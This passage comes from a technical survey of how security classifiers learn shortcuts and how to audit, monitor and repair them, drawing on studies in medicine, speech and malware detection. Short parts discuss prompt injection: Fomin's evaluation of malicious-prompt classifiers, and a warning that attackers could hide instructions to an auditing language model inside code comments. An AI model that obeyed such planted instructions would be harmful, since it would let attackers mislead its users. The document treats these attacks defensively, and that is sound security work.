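The lower bound has to hold at every check at once, so it is looser than the one from an ordinary confidence interval. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. Labels can arrive late or in batches, but this delays the alarm.

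Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on a network that classifies handwritten digits. They altered the images and allowed the error rate to rise by up to ten percentage points. Among the alterations they illustrate, only shifting the digits consistently triggered an alarm, although it looked like the least harmful change to a person. A test for any difference in the images could also have reacted to changes that did little harm.

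A long period of low error can delay the alarm because the method averages over all the time since deployment. Suppose U is 7.5% and ε is five points, so the average has to exceed 12.5%. If the error rate is 5% for the first 10,000 labelled items and then jumps to 30%, the average will reach that level only after more than 4,000 further labels. Starting a new test at every item, as in the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, would speed up detection.

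The labeled flows also have to be representative of the traffic. If they come only from alerts, the method tracks the share of alerts that are false and cannot detect missed attacks. Even with a random sample, if 100 of every million flows are attacks, missing all of them adds only 0.01 percentage points to the error rate. A team could track recall separately on newly planted attacks, as long as these are varied enough to resemble real ones.

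*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to cases with few true labels. Another model labels the remaining data, and the true labels are used to correct that model's bias. Suppose the classifier's error rate is 8% when measured against the other model's labels on 10,000 items without true labels. On 200 items with true labels, its error rate is 9% measured against the other model's labels and 12% measured against the true ones. The method adds the three-point difference to the 8% and estimates an error rate of 11%.

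This correction keeps the estimate unbiased even if the second model is poor, provided that the labelled items are a random sample of the same data. A good second model makes the estimate more precise, so the alarm can come sooner. But if both models rely on the same shortcut and always agree, the second model's labels imply an error rate of zero. The 10,000 unlabelled items then add nothing to the estimate from the 200 true labels.

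## Audit methods from medicine, speech and text moderation

Like security classifiers, classifiers that read X-rays, detect fake voices or filter harmful text learn shortcuts, and their owners get too few labels after release. Researchers in these fields have developed audit methods that security teams could borrow. Many of these methods assume that the people whose data is classified do not react to the classifier. This is reasonable in medicine, because patients do not adapt to it, but less so in text moderation. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) notes that users adopt coded language to avoid enforcement. Security teams that use a method relying on this assumption can approve a classifier that attackers will soon evade.

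### Hospital markers on chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers reported neural networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) pointed out that many of these researchers had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. A network could therefore use any difference between the sources to predict the diagnosis, much as a security classifier can use an attacker's address to predict the label in a testbed.

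DeGrave and colleagues built a similar dataset from 408 positive images, collected from publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from one American hospital. Their network did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler models did no better. The gap remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so a difference in labelling could not explain it. A network trained on the Spanish images, where both classes came from the same region, also did badly on the other dataset.

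To find out what the network used, they computed attribution maps, which often highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body. The style of these markers differed between the sources. They then swapped markers between COVID-19-positive and COVID-19-negative images. Adding a marker typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

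The random patches are a control, like the harmless dead code that Rahman and colleagues inserted. For network flows, an auditor could compare the effect of changing the time-to-live value with the effect of changing a field nobody suspects of being a shortcut.

Testing a model at another hospital reveals shortcuts only if they fail there. DeGrave and colleagues found one that probably still worked, because patients' positions in the image differed between the classes in both datasets. They concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of disease. That conclusion assumes that shortcuts caused the entire drop in performance at new hospitals, although differences in patients or equipment may have caused some of it.

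Such external tests are even weaker when there is an adversary, because the attackers recorded on a second network had no reason to evade this classifier. The marker swap loses less of its value as a test because an attacker can make the same edit.

Auditors can also check a dataset before anyone trains a classifier on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each detect one kind of artefact. If such a model can separate positive from negative images, the artefact predicts the diagnosis. The models detected shortcuts in image sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a dataset made by computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. D'hooge and colleagues did much the same with single columns of flow tables. The medical method would suit artefacts that no single column records, such as a project's coding style.

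### Varying how much a model encodes

Age is harder to judge than a hospital marker because it is a real risk factor for many diseases but can also be a shortcut. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, developed a test for this case. They define a shortcut as an effect of age that makes a model less fair without considerably improving its performance. The test works as follows:

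1. Add a second output to the network, so that it predicts the patient's age as well as the disease.
2. During training, strengthen or reverse the influence of the age output on the rest of the network, so that the network encodes more or less information about age.
3. Repeat this at 25 strengths with five random starts each, which gives 125 networks.
4. Measure how accurately a simple model can predict age from each network's internal representation.
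5. Measure how much each network's recall and false-positive rate vary with the patient's age.
6. Check whether the results of steps 4 and 5 are correlated.

The table shows results for effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and for acne. Brown and colleagues measured age information by the error in predicting age, so a negative correlation means that networks with less age information were fairer.

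| Condition and training data | Age gap between classes, in years | Correlation | p-value | Shortcut? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | 3.1 | −0.22 | 0.016 | Yes |
| Effusion, gap widened | 11.2 | −0.67 | below 0.001 | Yes |
| Effusion, ages balanced | about 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 | No |
| Acne | 18.6 | −0.18 | 0.075 | No |

The test clearly detected the shortcut that the researchers had strengthened, but its other verdicts are less certain. The correlations for acne and for the original effusion data are almost the same, and their verdicts differ only because they fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. Training more networks could change the verdict for acne. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the test shows whether a shortcut is statistically present, not how much harm it does.

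Among networks that encoded about the same amount of age information, error rates varied by about 1.6% per decade of age in those trained on balanced data and by 47% in those trained on the widened gap. An auditor who can identify the attacking machine from a detector's internal representation therefore hasn't shown that the detector uses that information.

For flows, the second output could predict the sending machine or its operating system, and for code it could predict the project. A random forest has no such output, but an auditor could reweight the training data instead. The data must include both classes at each value of the attribute. CyberFlowIoT-GICAP would be a poor choice because one machine sent nearly all the attacks in most categories, leaving few attacks from other machines for measuring recall.

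An audit also needs a different summary score when attackers can choose the attribute. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks from Linux machines and 20% of those from Windows machines, and 90% of the recorded attacks came from Linux. Average recall is 87.5%. Once attackers notice the difference and switch to Windows or imitate it, recall falls to 20%. The audit should therefore report the lowest recall across the attribute values that attackers can easily adopt or imitate.

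Shortcut testing also requires a record of the attribute. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) examines methods for finding patient groups that nobody recorded. The main difficulty with these methods is that no labels exist to confirm that a discovered group is real. A security team is better placed because, if it suspects that a detector fails on attacks made with a particular tool, it can run the tool to produce attacks known to come from it.

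### After release in hospitals

Hospitals have only recently begun to monitor their classifiers systematically. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* reports that 58.1% of hospitals in a national US sample monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, and that most of those had no continuous drift detection. The Mayo Clinic has released 17 of its own algorithms into radiology practice since 2019, and *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has recently put more effort into monitoring them.

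Missed cases are easier to find in radiology than in network security because radiologists usually read even the images that a classifier calls normal. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports and compares them with a classifier's predictions. When the two differ, staff inspect the case. The paper also warns that the extracted labels can be wrong, and that a classifier's prediction can change the outcome used to judge it. For example, if a prediction of illness leads to early treatment, the illness may never appear, and the prediction will look wrong.

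A language model could extract labels from analysts' incident tickets in the same way, but most tickets are about alerts, so most missed attacks would stay unlabelled. An analyst who disconnects a machine after an alert may also never learn whether an attack would have followed.

Hospitals lose this advantage when they let a classifier report normal X-rays by itself. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists should then read a random selection of them. This is the same remedy as checking unflagged flows, and it works against attackers as long as they cannot influence which items are sampled. However, a sample of the same size can contain far fewer errors on a network. If 1% of the "normal" X-rays show disease, a sample of 300 will contain about three that do. On a network with 100 attacks per million flows, 300 unflagged flows would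 contain an average of 0.03 attacks even if the detector missed every one.

Some medical systems update themselves when the data change. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* summarises a study of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals, in which a monitor that needed no labels detected harmful changes. During the pandemic, updating the model after each alarm raised its AUC by 0.44 compared with a fixed model. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Since it cannot exceed 1, the fixed model's AUC was at most 0.56, hardly better than guessing, so almost any sensible update would have helped.

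This method transfers badly to security because it assumes that harmful changes are visible in the inputs and that nobody has manipulated the new data. An attacker could avoid the alarm by making changes slowly, or trigger it deliberately and supply misleading data for the update. Even in medicine, according to the same review, the study does not justify continual updating without control over each change.

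### Added silence in fake voices

Fake-voice detectors face attackers, and their developers have produced the clearest formal account of a shortcut. In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) separate three influences on a recording: the trace that speech synthesis leaves in the sound; accidental choices by whoever produced the fakes, such as how much silence to leave at the start; and outside conditions, such as a telephone line, that affect real and fake voices alike.

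Let Y be the label, Z the trace of synthesis, S the accidental choice and R the detector's internal representation of the recording. Rubio and colleagues define a confounded shortcut by two conditions:

1. P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y) in the training data, so the accident predicts the label.
2. P(R | S, Z) ≠ P(R | Z), so the detector encodes the accident in addition to what the trace contains.

The second condition is too weak on its own, because Brown and colleagues showed that a model can encode an attribute without its errors depending on it. Rubio and colleagues used a stronger test. They added four seconds of silence or noise to the recordings, kept the alert threshold fixed, and calculated the change in a weighted measure of errors. Silence contains no trace of synthesis, so adding it would not affect an ideal detector.

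The table gives approximate costs on the ASVspoof 2019 test set when the silence came at the start, calculated from the relative changes in the paper. Lower costs are better. "Trimming" means that the developers randomly removed silences during training and also added echoes, background noise and other distortions.

| Training | Original recordings | Silence added to fakes | Silence added to all recordings |
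|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 data | 0.004 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 2019 and newer data | 0.006 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2019 data, with trimming | 0.203 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 2019 and newer data, with trimming | 0.261 | 0.20 | 0.52 |

The first detector clearly relied on silence. More training data reduced the damage but did not remove it, and the newer data contained the same bias. Rubio and colleagues say that trimming made the detectors fully independent of silence, but the figures do not support this. The third detector's cost rose by half when only the fakes changed, and the fourth's doubled when all the recordings changed. With silence added to the fakes, the third detector was slightly worse than the first.

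Relative changes can also understate an effect. On a later test set, adding noise to the start of the fakes raised the first detector's cost by only 67%, compared with more than 6,000% on the 2019 set. Rubio and colleagues attribute the difference to changes in how the later set was prepared, but most of it comes from the detector's much higher cost before the noise was added. The cost rose from 0.30 to about 0.50, an increase of about 0.20, compared with about 0.26 on the 2019 set.

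The framework would help an auditor separate shortcuts from ordinary network problems. For a port-scan detector, Z is the pattern of probes, S might be the time-to-live value, and packet loss is an outside condition. The auditor would check whether time-to-live predicts the label in the training data, then change its value in the recorded packets, rebuild the flows and measure the detector's errors again. For a vulnerability detector, Z is the missing check and S might be the project's formatting.

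Rubio and colleagues also attribute a drop in performance to an outside condition when it is similar across detectors, because telephone compression reduced the performance of all their detectors by similar amounts. That rule is risky for security tools because two detectors trained on the same testbed may have learned the same shortcut, and both would then fail equally when the shortcut changes.

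The silence test is still useful against an adversary, since a forger can easily add silence to every fake. The assumption that nobody can alter Z is weaker. Adding silence afterwards doesn't erase the trace of synthesis, but a forger can switch to a synthesiser that leaves a fainter trace, and a network attacker can scan more slowly. A detector that passes the test may therefore still be easy to evade.

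### Leaving out a whole dataset

Companies use malicious-prompt classifiers to protect language models from attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model will read. Developers often combine many datasets, then split the mixture at random for training and testing. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets totalling 105,000 prompts. Six datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could often find the right label by recognising which dataset a prompt came from.

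Fomin trained simple linear classifiers on the internal activations of language models. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, he tested on each dataset in turn after training on all the others. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out. Across four language models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Part of the gap may come from pooling the scores of classifiers trained on different data, since those scores may not share a scale. But accuracy on individual datasets also fell, in one case from 94.5% when the training data included the same source to 69.1% when it did not.

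The average was also a poor guide to individual results. The classifier detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a collection of prompt injections, when it used Llama's activations, but none when it used a small Qwen model's.

To find the features responsible, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full classifier, wⱼ, with its weight when dataset i was missing:

rⱼ = minᵢ wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

This is the feature's retention. A value near 1 means the weight hardly depends on any one dataset, and a low or negative value suggests a shortcut.

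In the two-feature example, suppose S, the time-to-live value, agrees with the label 95% of the time on one network and 50% on another of equal size, while Z, the sign of port scanning, agrees 85% of the time on both. Without the first network, S gets a weight of zero and Z keeps its weight, so S has a retention of 0 and Z has a retention of 1. But if S agreed with the label 95% of the time on both networks, its retention would also be 1, and the auditor would miss the shortcut.

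Of the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama, 14 (28%) had a retention below 0.5. For Gemma-3-27B, the share was 44%. The 0.5 cut-off is arbitrary, and Llama's share would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

Low retention shows that a feature depends on a dataset, but the feature may not be a shortcut. For example, a feature that correctly recognises attacks through software tools will lose its weight when the only dataset containing such attacks is missing. Removing the 14 suspect features also lowered the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried similar information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these features cause the gap.

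For flows, an auditor could rebuild every dataset from its packets with the same program, so that the columns match, and then leave out one testbed at a time. For code, the auditor could leave out whole projects. The method assumes that the remaining datasets don't share shortcuts with the missing one, but many intrusion datasets do share them, because their traffic comes from fixed attacking machines and simulated users. Retention applies directly only to linear models, though an auditor could compare SHAP scores for other kinds.

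Fomin states that the test measures differences between existing datasets, not resistance to attackers who adapt, and cites work in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences. A large gap is good evidence against a classifier, but a small gap is weak evidence of how it will perform against an attacker.

### Shortcuts as executable rules

The methods above need an auditor to suspect a feature or to have several datasets. UNMASK, a system that Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) present in *UNMASK*, uses a language model to propose the suspects. Its main test case was a classifier that reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Such classifiers often learn to treat words like "never" as a sign of contradiction. UNMASK works as follows:

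1. Show a language model unlabelled training examples, and have it write possible surface patterns as short rules that a computer can run.
2. Run each rule on the training data and keep those that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another.
3. Check whether the classifier chooses that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. Have a language model edit examples to remove the pattern and keep the meaning, and use a second model to check the edits.
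5. Confirm the shortcut if the classifier's probability for the label falls significantly.

Ten rules passed the statistical test. Editing confirmed nine of them for BERT, a widely used language model, but only six for RoBERTa, its successor. One rule applied when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no". In the data, the odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when this rule applied, yet neither model relied on it. An auditor who had tested only the data would have wrongly concluded that both models used this shortcut.

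As a control, Ravuru and Srivastava tested classifiers of positive and negative reviews, where emotional words are the evidence itself. None of the 13 rules they could test was confirmed. The classifiers may still have used such words, because an edit that has to preserve the meaning will probably replace one negative word with another, so the evidence remains.

In a manual check of 100 edits, 94 kept the correct label. The system often removed several patterns at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit on each pattern's own effect. It cannot find a shortcut that nobody can write as a rule, such as a vague difference in style.

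UNMASK would suit source code well. A rule could select code with conditions that can never be true, which the detectors tested by Das and colleagues had apparently learned to treat as a sign of safe code. The auditor could check each edit by running an input that triggers the flaw, which is stronger evidence than a language model's opinion. For network flows, a rule might select connections in which the server sent about 11,595 bytes, the size of the one web page attacked in CICIDS2017. Flows would be harder to edit, because changing one field can make a flow impossible. Replaying the attack against a different page would avoid this problem.

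Each confirmed rule is useful against an adversary because it describes a way to evade the current classifier. The team can also run the rules on each week's traffic to see whether the patterns become rarer. However, the list will never be complete, and attackers can look for patterns the language model did not propose. They might also hide instructions to that model in code comments or network messages (prompt injection), so the auditor should treat such text as untrusted.

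### Incident reports and outside reviewers

Medical regulators also watch for failures through post-market surveillance, which means collecting evidence about devices already in use. In the United States, manufacturers and others report problems to a database run by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to *From model failure to system harm*, 16% of 266 reports about devices with machine learning described actual harm, but such reports cannot show how often harm occurs. The same paper says that 43 of 903 AI devices authorised by the FDA have been recalled.

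The main assumption behind incident reporting is that somebody notices a failure and reports it. This is doubtful even in medicine, where reporting rates are typically low, and missed intrusions are harder to notice than medical failures. Shared incident reports would at least help other organisations look for the same weakness.

A more useful practice is to attach a label to each classifier. The hospital platform in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) shows doctors a model's results only if the model has a versioned label. The label lists the model's intended use, its performance overall and by patient group, its known failures and the date of its last revalidation. A detector's label could list the networks and dates in its training data, its recall for each type of attack, and the shortcuts that auditors have tested for.

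Hospitals can share such a label widely, but a public list of a detector's weaknesses would help attackers. Independent reviewers could read the full label in confidence and publish a shorter verdict. They would also need the raw packets or source code, a test set that the developers have never used, and permission to launch attacks. Without these, they could only repeat the developers' own tests and would probably miss the same shortcuts the developers missed.

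### Whether the EU AI Act requires monitoring

Articles 72 and 73 of the European Union's AI Act require providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release and report serious incidents, as Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. These duties generally do not apply to tools used only for cybersecurity, even in critical infrastructure such as power grids.

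Under the EU AI Act, an AI system in critical infrastructure is high-risk if it is a safety component, meaning that it directly protects people or physical equipment. The Act's explanatory text, quoted in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page classifies a system very similar to an intrusion detector as not high-risk. The system monitors an electricity grid's communication network, alerts security staff, and operates separately from the equipment that controls the grid. A system that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns can be high-risk. A detector that could disconnect part of the grid by itself would therefore need a separate legal assessment.

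The exclusion has other limits. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines* describes a second route, which covers safety components of regulated products that need an outside assessment. It also lists employment among the sensitive uses. A tool like Google's Facade, which scores employees' behaviour, might count as an employment use, depending on its stated purpose. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 are not binding.

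The dates are also less clear than the exclusion. National Law Review gives compliance deadlines of December 2027 for sensitive uses and August 2028 for regulated products, while Digital Policy Alert says the monitoring duties for regulated products began to apply in August 2026. Most operators of intrusion and vulnerability detectors will have to decide for themselves how much to monitor.

### Which methods work against an adversary

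The table summarises how far each method can be trusted when attackers adapt.

| Method | Main assumption | Against an adversary | Use on flows or code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing at another hospital | Shortcuts fail there | Weak, because the recorded attackers had not adapted | Another network or project |
| Swapping markers, with random patches as a control | The edit leaves the evidence intact | Works, because attackers can make the same edit | Time-to-live values, formatting |
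| Shortcut testing | The attribute is on record and varies in both classes | Works in part, if the auditor reports the worst value | Sending machine, project |
| Expert review of random "normal" cases | The sample is random and the experts are right | Works, but rare attacks require very large samples | Unflagged flows or functions |
| Updating after a drift alarm | Harm is visible and new data are honest | Fails if attackers change slowly or supply false data | Only with human approval |
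| Adding silence to recordings | Nobody can alter the core evidence | Works for the shortcut, not for the core evidence | Rewritten packets, reformatted code |
| Leaving out a dataset | Datasets do not share shortcuts | Weak, because the data are fixed | Whole testbeds or projects |
| Coefficient retention | Core features keep their weight | Weak, for the same reason | Linear models, or SHAP scores for others |
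| UNMASK | A short rule can express the shortcut | Works for confirmed rules, but the list is incomplete | Better for code than for flows |
| Incident reports | People notice and report failures | Fails for attacks that stay hidden | Warnings to other operators |
| Independent review | Reviewers get full access | Works if they may attack and keep details private | Both |

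## Repairing a classifier after a shortcut is found

Operators who confirm a shortcut usually have to keep the classifier running while they repair it. Repairs can take minutes or months, and the quick ones mostly leave the shortcut in place. The table lists the repairs from quickest to slowest.

| Repair | Main cost | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Change the alert threshold | More false alarms or more missed attacks | Acceptable recall and false-positive rate on new cases where the shortcut misleads |
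| Send affected cases to people or fixed rules | Analysts' time, or upkeep of the rules | Few errors in a random sample of these cases, and a manageable workload |
| Remove the feature | Any real signal it carried | Better scores in another environment, with no attack type lost |
| Rebalance the data | New data, or noisier training | Similar recall for every value of the shortcut |
| Retrain for stability | Longer training, and data from several environments | Better scores in an environment that played no part in training |
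| Redefine the task | New data, labels and working practices | Right answers on cases that the old inputs could not separate |

### Thresholds and rules

The two-feature classifier from the first section relies on S, the time-to-live value, so attackers can cut its recall to zero by disguising that value. It still scores disguised flows that show signs of port scanning at 23%, so lowering the threshold to 20% would bring recall back to 85%. If harmless traffic has not changed, the false-positive rate would rise from 5% to 19%, and analysts would get nearly four times as many false alarms.

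The operator could instead leave the threshold alone and send analysts the flows that look like scans but have an ordinary time-to-live value. But about 14% of harmless flows fit that description, far too many to read. A fixed rule could reduce the number by passing on only flows from machines that tried more than 500 ports in an hour. An attacker could evade this rule by scanning slowly, but not by disguising the time-to-live value. The operator can test either repair by launching scans with disguised values and counting how many raise an alert.

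### Removing the feature

After a developer deletes a feature, the classifier may learn the same shortcut from the features that remain. For example, the initial window size may still reveal the sender's operating system after the time-to-live value is gone. An auditor can check for this by training a small model to predict the deleted feature from the others. If the model predicts it well, the shortcut is still available, and the auditor has to edit some flows to find out whether the retrained classifier uses it. Overlap between features is one reason why feature removal with ShortcutCatcher recovered only part of the lost score.

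Sometimes a developer can remove the accidental part of a feature and keep the rest. Wang and colleagues replaced TCP sequence numbers, which identify a connection, with the difference between the numbers of neighbouring packets, which reflects packet length. In recognising apps through a VPN, NetMamba's accuracy was 96.2% with the original numbers, 85.7% with zeros in their place and 87.0% with differences. A decision tree lost about one percentage point with zeros and half a point with differences, so the loss depends heavily on the model. These tests used the same dataset for training and testing, so they measure the accuracy lost on that dataset and don't show whether the classifier became more reliable on other data.

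Removing a shortcut feature can also stop a classifier from detecting one type of attack, because the feature may be a shortcut for most attacks but a weak, real signal for another. In CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, recall on DNS beaconing fell from 28% to zero when the classifiers had only behavioural features. If beacons made up 2% of all attacks, overall recall would fall by only about 0.6 points, which would be easy to miss. The developer should therefore compare recall for each attack type before and after the removal, and keep the old feature in a separate rule if one type depends on it.

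### Rebalancing the data

Rebalancing makes the shortcut useless during training. In the two-feature example, S agrees with the label on 9,500 of 10,000 flows and conflicts with it on 500. If the developer counts each conflicting flow 19 times, S matches the label only half the time, while Z (the sign of port scanning) still matches it 85% of the time, so the classifier learns to rely on Z. Training also becomes noisier because 500 flows now carry half the weight, which makes the whole set only about as informative as 1,900 equally weighted flows. Collecting more attacks from ordinary-looking machines would be better, but slower.

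For code, a developer can balance the training data by adding the repaired version of every vulnerable function. Both versions share most of their names, formatting and length, so these no longer predict the label. Niklas Risse and Marcel Böhme tried this with six language models for code in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*. Models trained on ordinary Devign data averaged 65.7% accuracy on Devign's test set and 43.4% on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. Training on pairs raised accuracy on the pairs to 59.8% but lowered it on Devign's test set to 55.9%. About 54% of Devign's functions are labeled safe, so on the ordinary test the retrained models were only slightly more accurate than labeling everything safe.

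### Training on transformed code

Another way to weaken a code classifier's reliance on a shortcut is to train on code altered by semantics-preserving transformations, such as renaming parameters or inserting comments. Risse and Böhme applied ten such transformations, and a random mixture of them, to the training data, the test data or both. The table shows how many points the six models lost on average compared with unedited code.

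| Training code | Test code | Devign, accuracy | VulDeePecker's dataset, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Transformed | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Transformed | Same transformation | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Transformed | Different transformation | 3.2 | 5.9 |

Training on the same transformation recovered most of the loss (69.0% on Devign and 66.2% on the other dataset, averaged over the models). Training on a different transformation made the loss slightly worse. The extra loss of 0.7 points on Devign may be chance, but neither dataset showed any sign that the benefit carried over. The models had apparently learned to ignore one kind of edit rather than to recognise flaws.

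Training on a random mixture of nine transformations recovered part of the loss on the tenth. Several of the transformations are similar, though, which weakens the evidence that the repair generalises. Three of them add or remove comments, for example, so a model tested on one of these had usually trained on another. A developer who wants a stronger test should leave a whole kind of edit out of training.

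### Discounting names at prediction time

Rahman and colleagues wanted to avoid retraining large models on randomised names, which takes a long time. Their system, CausalVul, keeps an existing code model and adds a small network that makes the final prediction. It works as follows:

1. Take the existing model's internal representation of a training function.
2. Choose another training function that has the same label and shares misleading names with the first. Take its representation from the model's early layers, which mostly capture surface features.
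3. Train the small network to predict the label from both representations, so that it tends to get its information about names from the second.
4. To classify a new function, combine its representation with those of 40 randomly chosen training functions, one at a time, and average the 40 predictions.

The average approximates this formula:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_M P(Y | x, M) · P(M)

Here x is the code, Y is the label and M is the names. The term do(X = x) means setting the code to x regardless of the habits that normally go with it. Each set of names is therefore weighted by how common it is overall, not by how often it occurs with code like x.

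The same calculation repairs the two-feature classifier. A scanning flow scores 99% with a suspicious time-to-live value and 23% without one. Half the training flows have a suspicious value, so the average score is 61%. For a flow without scanning, the average is 39%. The classification now depends only on scanning and is right 85% of the time on either network, but the classifier's confidence is too low and needs recalibrating.

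CausalVul's results were more modest. The table shows F1 for two models trained on BigVul, before the repair and with the best repair variant.

| Test | CodeBERT before | CodeBERT after | UniXcoder before | UniXcoder after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BigVul code | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Misleading variable names | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Misleading library calls | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
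| Devign | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Flagging every function in Devign gives an F1 of about 0.65, which makes the large percentage gains there less impressive. On BigVul with misleading library calls, both repaired models were still barely better than flagging every function. When GraphCodeBERT, a third model, was trained on Devign, two of the method's three variants for library calls lowered its F1 on misleading calls, from 0.47 to 0.35 and 0.39.

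The gains are small, probably because the existing model's representation still contains the names, which averaging over other functions cannot remove. Risse and Böhme also point out that the tests covered only the kinds of edit that CausalVul was built to resist.

### Training across time periods

The repairs so far require somebody to name the shortcut. Invariant training instead looks for patterns that hold in several environments. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TIF*, applied it to Android malware by treating each month of training data as an environment. Their system first trains a neural network to separate malware from harmless apps within each month. It then continues training with this objective:

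L = L_class + α · L_group + β · L_inv

L_class is the ordinary classification loss. L_group encourages apps of the same class to gather around several typical examples, because malware families differ too much to share one. The weights α and β set how much the last two terms count. The final term penalises instability:

L_inv = (1/|E|) Σ_e [ ∂R_e(s_e · φ) / ∂s_e ]², evaluated at s_e = 1

E is the set of months, φ is the network's score and R_e is its average loss in month e. The factor s_e multiplies all of that month's scores. If a slightly different factor would reduce the loss in some month, the network's confidence is too high or too low for that month and the penalty rises.

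Suppose a feature is right 95% of the time in January and 60% in June. If a network gives it one fixed weight, that weight will be too low for January and too high for June, so both months add to the penalty. A feature that is right 85% of the time every month adds nothing to the penalty once the network has given it the correct weight.

Zheng and colleagues trained on apps from 2014 and tested on later apps, up to June 2025, using 357,344 apps in all. The table shows the area under time (AUT) for DeepDrebin's F1 score.

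| Training | 2015 | 2018 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.859 | 0.726 | 0.689 | 0.638 |
| With grouping, without the stability penalty | 0.913 | 0.750 | 0.720 | 0.658 |
| Full TIF | 0.928 | 0.794 | 0.717 | 0.665 |

TIF gained about seven points in 2015 and 2018 but less than three by 2021. Grouping alone accounted for most of the gain in 2015. The stability penalty added 1.5 points that year, 4.4 in 2018 and nothing in 2021, so it seems to help, but less than the headline results suggest.

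The penalty can account only for changes that occurred during the training period. If a shortcut held in every month of 2014, TIF does not penalize it, and the classifier will fail when a new Android version or a new kind of malware breaks the pattern. The results by family fit this explanation. In the earliest of ten test periods, TIF gained 3.8 points on families from the training data but only 1.5 on new families. In the last period, it gained 4.2 points on families from the training data and 2.4 on new ones. Zheng and colleagues exclude attackers who adapt to the classifier from the scope of their study.

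The best period length also depends on changes nobody can foresee. Monthly environments scored higher than quarterly ones in 2015 (0.928 to 0.915) but lower in 2023 (0.665 to 0.690).

Stability over time does not make a feature a core feature either. For the adware family Airpush, the two most important features in the training data were the same with and without TIF, even though Zheng and colleagues argue that TIF learns what malware needs to do, such as checking for a network connection. These features were a standard web address found in Android layout files and the address of the Google Play store, which Arp and colleagues had found could reveal the market an app came from.

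TIF roughly tripled DeepDrebin's training time per pass through the data but did not slow its predictions. In a test with regular updates, it reduced the number of updates from 65 to 38 and the labels used for them by 41.5%. However, the test used the true F1 each month to determine when to update, and calculating that requires many more labels than the updates do.

Every period should contain both attacks and harmless traffic, which is the harder requirement to meet with network data. CyberFlowIoT-GICAP cannot meet it because it has only one time window per attack type. An operator would have to stage the same attacks in each of several months, or use different networks as environments.

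### Attacking the network's concepts

In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) propose a repair that starts from a rule about what should count as evidence, such as that anything red and octagonal is a stop sign. They train small linear models, called probes, to detect concepts such as "red" and "octagonal" in a network's internal layers. A program then searches for a slight change to an image that breaks the rule, so that the probes still detect red and octagonal but the network no longer recognises a stop sign. Retraining on such images, with their correct labels, should teach the network to rely on the concepts.

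The researchers created a shortcut by pasting a small coloured rectangle into the training images, with a different one for each type of sign. A vision transformer trained on these images had an F1 of only 0.132 on the original data. Retraining with the concept attack raised the F1 to 0.939, compared with 0.926 for a standard attack, which only tries to change the predicted sign, and 0.925 for the reverse of the concept attack, which makes images fit the rules more closely. Most of the repair therefore came from retraining on altered images in general, and the concepts added about 0.01 to the F1.

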